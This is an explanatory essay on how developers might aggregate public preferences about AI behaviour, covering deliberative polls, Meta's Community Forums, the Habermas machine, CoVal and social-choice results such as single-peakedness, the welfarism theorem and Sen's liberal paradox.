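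Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89 percent of participants thought their own value had a fair position in it. In surveys, participants rated the process above two Polis exercises that the researchers ran with similar samples. These ratings show that people liked the process, but people may prefer a patient interview to a page of voting buttons regardless of what the developer does with the answers.

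The researchers also hoped the graph would find relevant experience without anyone appointing experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. The value these participants expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy", in 22 percent of those conversations. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as the researchers added more participants' votes, but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

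In another test, participants judged it wise to apply a card written for their own scenario 38.2 percent of the time, and a card written for a different scenario 38.3 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any situation, especially since the software showed each participant cards similar to her own.

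In Edelman and colleagues' account of the study, people who began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with values such as helping the girl consult trusted mentors. Supporters and opponents of abortion can both accept that value and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that the first answer was never the person's real value. They found that participants who began with ideological statements felt just as well represented by their final cards as everyone else did. Agreement on how to advise may be enough for a chatbot giving advice, but it would not be enough for a developer deciding whether the chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion.

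The votes on wisdom are the weakest part of the evidence, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story might sway people. A developer could measure this effect by showing some participants the same change in the opposite direction.

### Written reasons in OpenAI's surveys

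Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and could write in their native language. OpenAI used their written explanations in two ways, one of which was an automated procedure. A reasoning model drew on the explanations to propose changes to the Model Spec, and the procedure kept only the changes that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings.

In the other procedure, a researcher read the material and proposed changes. A model then tested each change against participants' explanations, checking whether they supported, contradicted or did not address the intention behind it. The researcher also noticed things that the automated procedure missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would care about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI expects the researcher-led procedure to become impractical as the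 number of participants grows.

Neither procedure shows that participants would have accepted the final wording, because OpenAI did not ask them. An explanation of one ranking may not support a general rule either. OpenAI notes that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could favour allowing erotica without thinking about children's safety.

CoVal, a dataset OpenAI published in 2026 from the same survey, turns reasons into criteria that other people can inspect. After removing unusable material, Hitzig and colleagues had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They also produced a shorter version with four highly rated criteria that don't conflict for most prompts.

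They then tested whether the criteria predict people's rankings of new responses. For 140 of the prompts, 982 people ranked three responses each. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. Given two responses, people preferred the one that better satisfied the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The criteria did better at predicting the group's combined ranking, getting about 75 percent of pairs in the right order. The short version of the criteria did as well as the long one.

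Reasons therefore carry some information about choices people haven't yet made, including choices by people who didn't write those reasons. This is the central claim in the case for collecting reasons, and few other studies have tested it directly. But the test was fairly easy, because a model had rewritten one of the three responses to satisfy additional criteria. The researchers also didn't compare the criteria with a reward model trained on the original rankings, so the study doesn't show that reasons predict choices better than rankings do.

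### Reasons given after the fact

A participant may choose a response because it is well written and then say they chose it because it was the most honest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that, on some psychological theories, reasons usually don't cause people's actions. They argue that reasons can still justify those actions, and that an AI system should act on what people can justify.

This is a good reply if the developer wants principles to defend in public. It is less helpful for predicting people's preferences, because a reason that didn't affect this choice may not affect the next one either. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes a method in which people divide points among policy options and explain their choices, and researchers estimate how each person ranks values such as those mentioned in the explanations. The method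 assumes that people will mention the values that influenced them. If they mention values that sound respectable instead, the estimate will overstate how much those values matter to them.

Asking about real past decisions, as the moral graph's interviewer did, may reduce this problem, but interviews can also create the values they are supposed to discover. Participants in that study said they understood better what mattered to them afterward. They may have found a value they already held or adopted one that GPT-4 put into words for them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, and that these range from passing wishes to long-term commitments. It is unclear which level should have authority.

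A developer who collects both rankings and reasons must therefore decide what to do when they conflict. OpenAI's automated procedure followed the rankings, whereas a constitution gives priority to the principles. The developer could also show the participant the conflict and let her revise either her ranking or her reason, which takes longer but leaves the decision to her.

### Who writes the reasons

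People differ in how well they explain themselves, so a procedure that uses explanations may give more influence to those who write fluently. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that participants varied in their ability and effort. This variation can affect the result through their scoring formula. In the full version of CoVal, a criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it.

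Suppose sixteen people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5. It counts for 5 × 2, or 10. If one participant writes her own criterion and rates it 10, it also counts for 10, because nobody else saw it and hers is the only rating. She can outweigh the sixteen by writing three such criteria. The researchers chose the formula to give more weight to widely rated criteria. A developer could strengthen that effect or ask other people to rate everyone's suggestions.

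A fixed menu lets people give reasons without writing anything, and interviews help those who struggle to put their values into words. Both shift influence to whoever writes the menu or designs the interviewer. Free text lets a developer see people's own words, but someone or something still has to interpret them.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree on what a model should do but have incompatible reasons. Participants 2 and 3 in the paradox both want a refusal, but participant 2 thinks the purpose is legitimate and the risk is high, and participant 3 thinks the opposite on both points. They form a majority if the developer asks only what the model should do, but no longer do if it asks for reasons and puts the premises to a vote.

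This is a reason not to demand shared reasons where people already agree on a response. It applies best to a single prompt. To extend the agreement to other prompts, the developer has to know what was wrong with this request. If a similar request has the same purpose but is plainly low-risk, participant 2 will want the model to answer, while participant 3 will still want it to refuse.

Some of the criteria in CoVal conflict. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted relevant Islamic context. The short version of the dataset contains neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants, because it keeps the most highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. A developer who trains on it gets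 a clear instruction but no record of who would have objected and why.

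## The view that opinions should count after deliberation

The two CoVal participants who disagreed about religious commentary each wrote a criterion alone, without having to answer the other. The political scientist James Fishkin thinks surveys like this collect the wrong opinions. He wants to know what a representative sample of the public would think after learning about an issue and hearing from people who disagree.

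Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, observe that most people think and know little about politics, and discuss it mainly with people who share their views. George Gallup, the pioneer of opinion polling, hoped polls would combine equal representation with deliberation. Ordinary polls give people equal weight but don't inform them.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the tension Fishkin sees between equality, wide participation and careful thought. A mass vote can include everyone and count them equally, but many voters won't have considered the question carefully. An online forum can host a large and serious discussion, but organised groups may dominate it. Fishkin gives up mass participation and lets a small sample deliberate on everyone's behalf.

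His view is about when to ask people and doesn't specify what form their answers should take. Participants can rank, score or grade options after a discussion as easily as before it.

### Deliberative polling

Fishkin's method, deliberative polling, has five steps.

1. A polling firm surveys a representative sample of the public about an issue.
2. The organisers invite members of the sample to a weekend of discussion and send them briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
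3. Participants talk in small, randomly assigned groups. A moderator makes sure that everyone takes part and steers the group neither toward nor away from agreement.
4. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer them in front of all the participants. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate.
5. Every participant answers the original survey questions again.

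Some polls also have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't deliberate. Participants don't have to agree on a verdict, so the organisers end up with a new set of individual opinions, which someone must still decide how to combine.

### Single-peaked preferences

Majority voting fails Arrow's conditions only because some combinations of rankings produce cycles. If deliberation made those combinations unlikely, majority voting would usually work. Some theorists hoped that rational discussion would produce unanimity, but List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) call this unattainable in any sizable population. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, they investigate a weaker condition that also rules out cycles.

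Suppose we arrange the options in a line. A participant's ranking is single-peaked on that line if she likes the options less and less as we move away from her favourite in either direction. A profile, which is the collection of all participants' rankings, is single-peaked if every ranking is single-peaked on the same line.

The three answers to the delicate question fall in a natural order from least to most cautious: direct (A), cautious (B), and refusal (C). Four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked on this order: A over B over C, B over A over C, B over C over A, and C over B over A. The other two put B last, as someone might if she thought a cautious answer combined the risks of answering with the unhelpfulness of refusing.

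In the three-person cycle that illustrates Arrow's problem, participant 1 ranks C last, participant 2 ranks A last and participant 3 ranks B last. However we arrange the three options on a line, somebody ranks the middle one last, so no arrangement works for all three participants.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why single-peaked profiles cannot produce cycles. If 101 participants stand in order of their favourite options, from left to right, the 51st person is the median, and her favourite beats every other option. Against any option to its left, it gets her vote and the votes of the 50 people to her right, because it lies between that option and their own favourites. The same reasoning applies to options on its right. The remaining rankings are still single-peaked after the winner is removed, so repeating the argument puts all the options in order without a cycle.

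Choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. A participant to the left of the median changes nothing by naming a favourite even further left. If she names one to the right of the median, she can only move the result away from what she wants.

Single-peakedness does not make up for missing information about strength of preference. The hundred people who judged the delicate question already have single-peaked rankings, and their median favourite is the direct answer in both case I and case II. That answer is at one end of the line, although List and colleagues describe the median choice as an attractive compromise.

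### Evidence from nine polls

List and colleagues think discussion can produce single-peaked preferences through "meta-agreement", in which people agree on what a disagreement is about without agreeing on the answer. Participants discussing energy might first realise that they are trading cost against the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person picks a favourite point on the line from cheapest to cleanest and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

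To test this, List and colleagues used nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. Six of the polls were for Texas electricity companies. The others concerned whether Australia should become a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut. For each issue, they found the line on which the most participants had single-peaked rankings and calculated those participants' share of the total.

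| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The share rose by about ten percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant on nine of the thirteen issues. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was in New Haven, on whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The options for that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Issues that had already received a lot of attention showed no overall gain, perhaps because people had already heard the arguments. The number of options, which affects the shares, also varied between issues, but the pattern remained after a rough adjustment for this.

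Participants' first choices became more alike on only four of the 13 issues and more scattered on the other nine. In the poll for one Texas company, SWEPCO, the number of people whose first choice was new wind or solar power fell from 103 before the weekend to 65 afterward, while the number who chose conservation rose from 25 to 115.

Only 149 of the 232 SWEPCO participants had a single first choice before the weekend, compared with 224 afterward. A ranking with joint favourites has no single peak, so part of the improvement may be due only to people no longer ranking options joint first. This cannot explain the result on revenue sharing, where 38 more people had single-peaked rankings but only ten more had a single first choice.

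The share with single-peaked rankings rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end, and by 5 points among the rest. This supports the idea that learning about the issue matters, though the better-informed participants may have differed in other ways too. Learning should have made little difference if participants were just copying politicians they trust, as critics had suggested they might. An experiment in New Haven gives stronger evidence that the discussions caused the change. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half second, and in each half most or all of the rise came while they were discussing it.

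The evidence that deliberation removes cycles is weaker, because on every issue one option already beat or tied with all the others before the weekend. The study therefore shows preferences moving further from cycles in groups that had none among their top options. The political scientist William Riker, who thought cycles made democratic results meaningless, accepted that a shared view of an issue would prevent them, but expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without having received much attention.

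Deliberation might even make group preferences less coherent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated deliberation on a computer and found that it tended to create irrational group preferences when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions.

Deliberation is more likely to prevent cycles when people choose between a few policies for an AI than when they rank many responses to a prompt. Three options can always be arranged on a line so that at least two thirds of people without ties in their rankings have single-peaked rankings. With five options, the guaranteed share falls to two fifteenths. On the two issues in the study with five options, only about a third of participants had single-peaked rankings even after deliberating.

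### Deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents

Meta has paid for the largest deliberative polls on AI behaviour, which it calls Community Forums. Its October 2023 forum asked what principles should guide chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, and 1,108 others formed control groups. Participants discussed 38 proposals by video on a Stanford platform that ran the discussions and prompted people who hadn't spoken.

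The table shows the percentage in favour of four ideas before and after deliberation.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Make chatbots humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
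| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

The control groups show that deliberation did not cause every change. German participants became more opposed to making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing users, and their average rating fell by 0.69 points on a scale with a midpoint of 5. But the average rating also fell by 0.50 points in the German control group, which had no discussions. Across 36 questions in four countries, 30 of the 144 changes differed significantly between participants and controls, compared with about seven expected by chance.

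Even these comparisons need care, because only 39 percent of the people invited took part, and they sometimes differed from the controls at the start. The largest effect in Germany was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' average rating rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the controls' fell from 6.02 to 5.49. Some of this may be because both groups started unusually far from the average and moved back toward it. The fall in support for using conversations without telling people is more convincing, since it was significantly larger than the change among controls in three of the four countries.

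Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about this and can control it. They also preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford, adds that they wanted users to choose actively whether an agent remembers them, rather than have memory on by default.

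In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to using agents in those fields with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

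The companies have described only modest effects on their products. Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents, and that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy. Its most specific example comes from an earlier forum on virtual reality, which Meta says played a direct role in adding a speech-detection tool for public spaces. Meta names no product change from the 2024 forum. After the 2025 forum, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already company priorities. In Coyne's terms, the companies treated considered opinions as evidence and kept the authority to decide.

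### The Habermas machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could mediate a discussion. They called their system the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements, for example 32. A reward model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion. The system combined these predictions using the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and resolves cycles by finding the strongest chains of majorities. Participants ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to write revised statements, and the group voted again. Each question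 took about 15 minutes.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, add that groups were less divided afterward and that the main results held in a representative British sample. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight. By removing parts of the system, the researchers found that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

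An earlier version added up predicted scores. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because scores require comparisons between people and may reward exaggeration. They therefore combine deliberation with purely ordinal information.

The experiment shows that AI can write statements people like, but not that their opinions became better informed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform participants, who are assumed to know the subject already. The machine also looks for common ground, whereas moderators in a deliberative poll must not push people toward agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should aim at consensus.

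*Habermolt* (2026) notes that although AI can summarise thousands of opinions, people must still find time to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save people time, but they would not hear the arguments themselves, so the result would be a prediction of the opinions they would form if they did.

### Calls for citizens' assemblies

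In 2026, several campaigners proposed giving deliberating citizens a larger role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies resemble deliberative polls, but their members usually work toward joint recommendations.

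The essay came after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the pace of AI development needed limits. Landemore and Tang think companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but will keep racing if they don't trust their rivals to slow down too. Landemore and Tang want to build that trust through independent checks and a witness all sides find credible. Evaluators hired by the companies could not reassure a rival government, so the essay turns to ordinary citizens.

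The speed of AI development suits deliberation in one respect, because the options can naturally be ordered from slow to fast. But the polls List and colleagues studied suggest that discussion changes the structure of opinion least on subjects people already argue about. The case for this assembly therefore depends more on whether governments would trust it than on whether it would avoid majority cycles.

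Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants local assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of AI governance. In September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues for looking beyond surveys because polls indicate only broadly how people might judge different proposals for regulating AI.

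### Group pressure and unequal voices

Discussion can make people's opinions worse. Members of a group that leans one way may hear mostly arguments for that side and become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. Participants may also conform to one another or defer to those with more education or status. *Deliberative Distortions?* looked for all three effects in deliberative polls and found no strong or regular pattern of any, though their extent depended on how organisers designed the discussion. The scattering of first choices on nine of List and colleagues' thirteen issues is also evidence against a general pressure to conform. These results do not apply to a group of like-minded people talking without a moderator or balanced materials.

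Organisers can share out speaking time more easily than influence. Stanford's platform manages the queue of speakers, and Meta helps participants with internet access and childcare. Chang and colleagues also weighted the final answers to match each country's population by age, gender and education. If few people without a degree attended, weighting can make their answers count for more, but because it happens after the discussion, it cannot add the arguments that absent people would have made.

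### Who writes the briefing

Participants learn about an issue from materials that someone else has chosen. This is especially concerning when a company pays for the forum, since the company can also influence which questions participants discuss. At Meta's 2023 forum, held in four countries that Meta chose, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The rise could mean that better information corrected unjustified fears, or that the materials were too favourable to AI.

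To guard against bias, Fishkin's method uses outside reviewers for the briefing materials and panels of experts with opposing views. Before the 2025 forum, academics and groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. A stronger test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, each written by a different side, and compare their conclusions. If the conclusions differed greatly, developers would have little reason to treat either set as the public's considered opinion.

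### People who did not deliberate

Before deliberation, 38 percent of Spanish participants in Meta's 2023 forum favoured humanlike chatbots and 41 percent opposed them. Afterward, 54 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. A developer who followed the opinion reached after deliberation would build humanlike chatbots for a country where most people had not heard the discussion and might still dislike the idea. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood start from the principle that important decisions in a democracy depend on the views of the people they will bind.

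A defender of deliberation can reply that the first answers were often weak evidence of what people wanted. Before the forum, 24 percent of American participants had no opinion on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse unrelated questions. Afterward, the share was 13 percent. The defender can also borrow Coyne's example of the jury, since people accept a jury's verdict without having served on the jury.

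The comparison with juries has limits. YouGov, the polling firm, interviewed about 16,000 people for Meta's forum, and only a third expressed interest in taking part. People who can't or won't give up a weekend have no say in the result, even if the final sample matches the population's demographics. A jury also decides under a law that citizens can change through elections, whereas users of a chatbot did not agree to let a company's forum decide for them.

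This objection is much weaker if the results are advice. A developer can use them to learn which opinions people keep after hearing counterarguments, and publish the arguments that changed people's minds. If a new sample of members of the public finds those arguments persuasive too, the developer has a better reason to follow the forum. If they still object after reading the arguments, the developer cannot dismiss their objection as uninformed.

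## The view that some preferences should be excluded and other facts admitted

A developer may still have grounds to set aside an informed objection because of its subject. Suppose the forty people who want the chatbot to refuse the delicate question would never ask it themselves and just don't want anyone else to get an answer. In case I, the cautious answer beats the direct one by 90 to 60 if everyone's utilities count, but the direct answer wins by 60 to 54 if only those of the sixty people who might ask count.

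Some theorists think a collective decision is legitimate only if it leaves out preferences like those of the forty. Many also want it to depend on facts other than preferences, such as whether a response is honest, whether it violates someone's rights, or who will have to live with the result.

### The welfarism theorem

A rule is welfarist if it ranks options only by how well off they leave each person. Few people would openly accept such a rule for a chatbot, since it treats a lie and an honest answer as equally good whenever both leave everyone equally well off. Yet Blackorby and Bossert explain that three harmless-looking conditions together require it, as long as there are at least three options:

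- Unlimited domain: the rule must work for every possible assignment of utilities.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is exactly as well off under A as under B, then A and B are equally good.
- Binary independence: Sen's form of independence, under which the order of A and B can change only if someone's utility for A or B does.

An example with two people shows why. In the first profile, an honest response gives Ana 3 and Ben 1, while an evasive one gives them 2 each. In the second, a flattering lie gives Ana 3 and Ben 1, while a vague reply gives them 2 each. Unlimited domain guarantees a third profile in which the honest response and the lie both give Ana 3 and Ben 1, while the evasive response and the vague reply both give them 2 each.

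In the third profile, Pareto indifference makes the lie as good as the honest response, and the vague reply as good as the evasive one. So the lie beats the vague reply exactly when the honest response beats the evasive one. Independence requires the same in the first two profiles, so the rule has to treat the lie just as it treats the honest response.

Blackorby and Bossert defend Pareto indifference with the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that if one option is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise, society risks making "empty gestures" that help nobody. They add that welfarists can still value liberty and autonomy for what they contribute to well-being. Critics would answer that the lie wrongs Ana even if she never finds out and never suffers for it.

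### A wider informational basis

The theorem is easier to understand if we ask what information each condition lets a rule use. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, proposes describing any rule by a "data filter", which keeps the facts the rule may use to compare two options and discards the rest.

| Condition | What a rule may use in comparing A and B, besides knowing which options are available |
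|---|---|
| Binary independence | Everyone's utilities for A and B, and what A and B are like |
| Pareto indifference | Everyone's utilities for A and B, and every other fact about the people |
| Both | Everyone's utilities for A and B |

A rule that satisfies both independence and Pareto indifference can use only utilities. Under independence alone, it could also use the fact that A is a lie, and under Pareto indifference alone, the fact that Ana is ill. A developer who wants honesty to count for its own sake must therefore give up Pareto indifference, while one who wants to consider people's circumstances can instead give up independence.

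Fleurbaey gives an example of the information that independence discards. Ana and Ben share two goods. In the first division, Ana gets 4 units of good 1 and 6 of good 2, and Ben gets 7 and 5. In the second, Ana gets 5 and 7, and Ben gets 6 and 4. If both value good 2 three times as much as good 1, neither envies the other under the first division, but Ben envies Ana under the second. If both value good 1 three times as much as good 2, Ana envies Ben under the first division, and neither envies the other under the second.

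With suitable zero points, each person's utilities for the two divisions are the same in both cases, so independence requires ranking the divisions the same way in both. A rule that also used information about how people value each other's shares could favour whichever division is free of envy.

A filter can also discard information about things people are responsible for. For example, a developer might compare policies by the settings each policy offers each user and ignore which settings users choose.

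Fleurbaey uses this approach to restate Arrow's problem as a trilemma. A reasonable rule that respects unanimous preferences must use at least one of three kinds of information: how satisfied people are, beyond how they rank the options; their views of unavailable options; and which options are available. Of these, the Borda rule uses only the third, so near-duplicate responses can change its result.

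### The liberal paradox

Rights conflict even with the weak Pareto principle, which says only that unanimous preferences should prevail. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority decisions can be illiberal. For instance, whether a person sleeps on his back or his belly should be up to him, whatever his neighbours prefer. Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

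Suppose Ana, an adult, asks a chatbot for an essay attacking Ben's religion. Ana wants to read it, but she would prefer that Ben had to read it instead. Ben wants nobody to read it. If someone must, he would rather read it himself, because he trusts his own faith to survive.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben reads it | Ana reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Ben | Nobody reads it | Ben reads it | Ana reads it |

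If Ana decides what she reads, "Ana reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". If Ben decides what he reads, "nobody reads it" ranks above "Ben reads it". But both prefer "Ben reads it" to "Ana reads it", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher, which completes a cycle. Making utilities comparable solves Arrow's problem but not this one, because the argument needs only the order of each person's preferences.

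Ana and Ben could make a contract in which he reads the essay and she gives up reading it. Both would get an outcome they prefer, and nobody would violate anyone's rights. But the chatbot would then have to make sure they kept to the deal.

Another solution is to ignore preferences about what other people read. The economist Julian Blau proved that the paradox arises only when people have such nosy preferences. A developer could also give up the Pareto principle in these cases and let Ana read the essay, even though both people would prefer something else.

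Republican accounts define freedom as not being subject to anyone else's arbitrary power. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this idea of freedom is formally very close to Sen's and also leads to a version of his paradox.

The example is simple partly because Ana's reading harms nobody. If she asked for help making a weapon, Ben's objection would also be about his own safety, and few people would call that nosy.

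### Weighing welfare against other values

Even after giving up the Pareto principle, a developer can weigh honesty against welfare only if a unit of utility has a fixed meaning. Suppose a response that contains a lie has a total utility of 10, an honest one has a total of 6, and the developer adds a bonus of 5 for honesty. The honest response wins by 11 to 10. If everyone's utilities are doubled, which changes only the unit, the totals become 20 and 12. The bonus is still 5, so the response with the lie wins by 20 to 17.

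Roberts works out what is possible when utility has no such fixed meaning. He drops the Pareto principle but keeps the requirement that an option not fall in the ranking when everyone comes to like it more.

| What a rule can compare | How honesty can be combined with welfare |
|---|---|
| Rankings only | It can't, because the rule must ignore everyone's preferences |
| Gains across people | It can't, because people's weights must stay the same for every option |
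| Levels across people | It can determine whose level of welfare counts |
| Gains and levels | It can determine how much weight each person gets |
| Utilities with a fixed meaning | It can count as a separate bonus |

Roberts illustrates the third row with freedom. A rule could judge a coercive society by its worst-off member and a free one by its median member. A developer could likewise judge a lie by the utility of the worst-off person and an honest response by that of the median person. If both responses give three people utilities of 4, 8 and 9, the honest response scores 8 and the lie scores 4. But when a response leaves everyone equally well off, the two measures are the same, so honesty doesn't affect its score. If the lie gives everyone 5 and the honest response gives everyone 4.9, the rule ranks the lie higher, however serious it is.

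Roberts's analysis does allow a rule to give one consideration absolute priority, for example by ranking every honest response above every dishonest one, whatever people's utilities are. Strict prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon, therefore need no common unit. Anyone who wants to allow a small lie for a large enough benefit does need a common unit, and must also say how much welfare honesty is worth.

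### Mistaken and malicious preferences

Filtering preferences is a more modest change, since it keeps people's welfare as the standard but doesn't count everything they ask for. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from informed ones, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with pneumonia may ask for a drug that won't work on his type of pneumonia, but in Harsanyi's view he really prefers the drug that would cure him. Harsanyi also disregards preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception, such as a taste adopted because it is fashionable.

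In other work, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, even when they are well informed. He thought that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill toward them, and that goodwill toward one person is no reason to help him hurt another. A developer who followed this view would give no weight to a participant's enjoyment of responses that humiliate a minority.

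Deciding what is good for someone is different from forcing it on them. Harsanyi thinks we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink but have no right to forcibly stop him from drinking, unless the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt others. A chatbot that declines to help with something self-destructive is like someone who won't buy the drink, at least while the user can easily get that help elsewhere.

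### Preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves do or get, from external preferences, about what others do or get. He thought that equal respect requires counting only personal preferences, because counting external ones leads to double counting. If Ana wants a direct answer and ten admirers also want her to have it, her wish counts eleven times as much as the same wish from someone without admirers.

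This reasoning excludes kind preferences as well as hostile ones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng similarly argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, because that welfare already counts in its own right.

Applied strictly, Dworkin's filter would discard much of what developers collect, because annotators usually judge responses that other people will receive, and a vote that "AI should be respectful" concerns everyone's conversations. The filter makes most sense when a developer uses preferences as evidence of how much each person would benefit. When participants vote on a common policy, they are supposed to consider other people, so ignoring their votes for doing so would defeat the purpose of the vote.

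Rankings also don't show whether someone's preference is about their own conversations or everyone's. A developer can find out by asking participants about each in a separate question.

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin calls cleaning up people's preferences "laundering". Laundering filters preferences before the count, whereas a right usually limits the result. In case I, suppose adults have a right to some answer to the delicate question, so the developer may not choose refusal. The cautious answer still beats the direct one by 90 to 60, because the forty people who object to others getting an answer influence the choice between the remaining options. The direct answer wins only if the developer also leaves out their preferences.

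### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Filters can't restore a preference that a person has stopped having. Sen and the political theorist Jon Elster have stressed that people often adjust their wishes to what they can get. Someone whose language a chatbot handles badly may expect little and rate a poor answer 8 out of 10, while an English speaker gives an answer of the same quality a 4. If the developer relies on these ratings, it will put its effort into improving the chatbot's English.

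Excluding the first person's rating would make things worse, since she would then have no influence. Harsanyi's method helps somewhat. If most knowledgeable people value something highly and one person shows no interest in it, he thinks we can usually assume she would want it if she knew more, unless something prevents her from benefiting. But a person can be fully informed about better service and still have given up hoping for it.

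Sen's solution is to measure what people are able to do and be, instead of how satisfied they feel. For example, a developer could check how often the chatbot gives correct medical advice in each language. Fleurbaey points out that this is compatible with the welfarism theorem, because "utility" in the theorem can stand for any measure of well-being. The theorem doesn't determine which measure to use, so that must be decided on other grounds.

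### Who controls the filter

Any rule for excluding preferences gives power to whoever decides what to exclude. Heath (1988) objects in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that excluding choices people make rashly or in strong excitement makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar worry about correcting human feedback for psychological biases. They ask whether the "true" values behind the feedback correspond to anything real, and whether developers could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient opinions.

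Harsanyi insists that the standard must be the person's own informed preferences, not the observer's values. But he concedes in a note that observers must rely on the best information they have, so observers with different information will attribute different informed preferences to the same person. The person, using his own information, will find that his informed preferences are the ones he already has. If he and the developer disagree about the facts, the filter will be applied using the developer's view of them.

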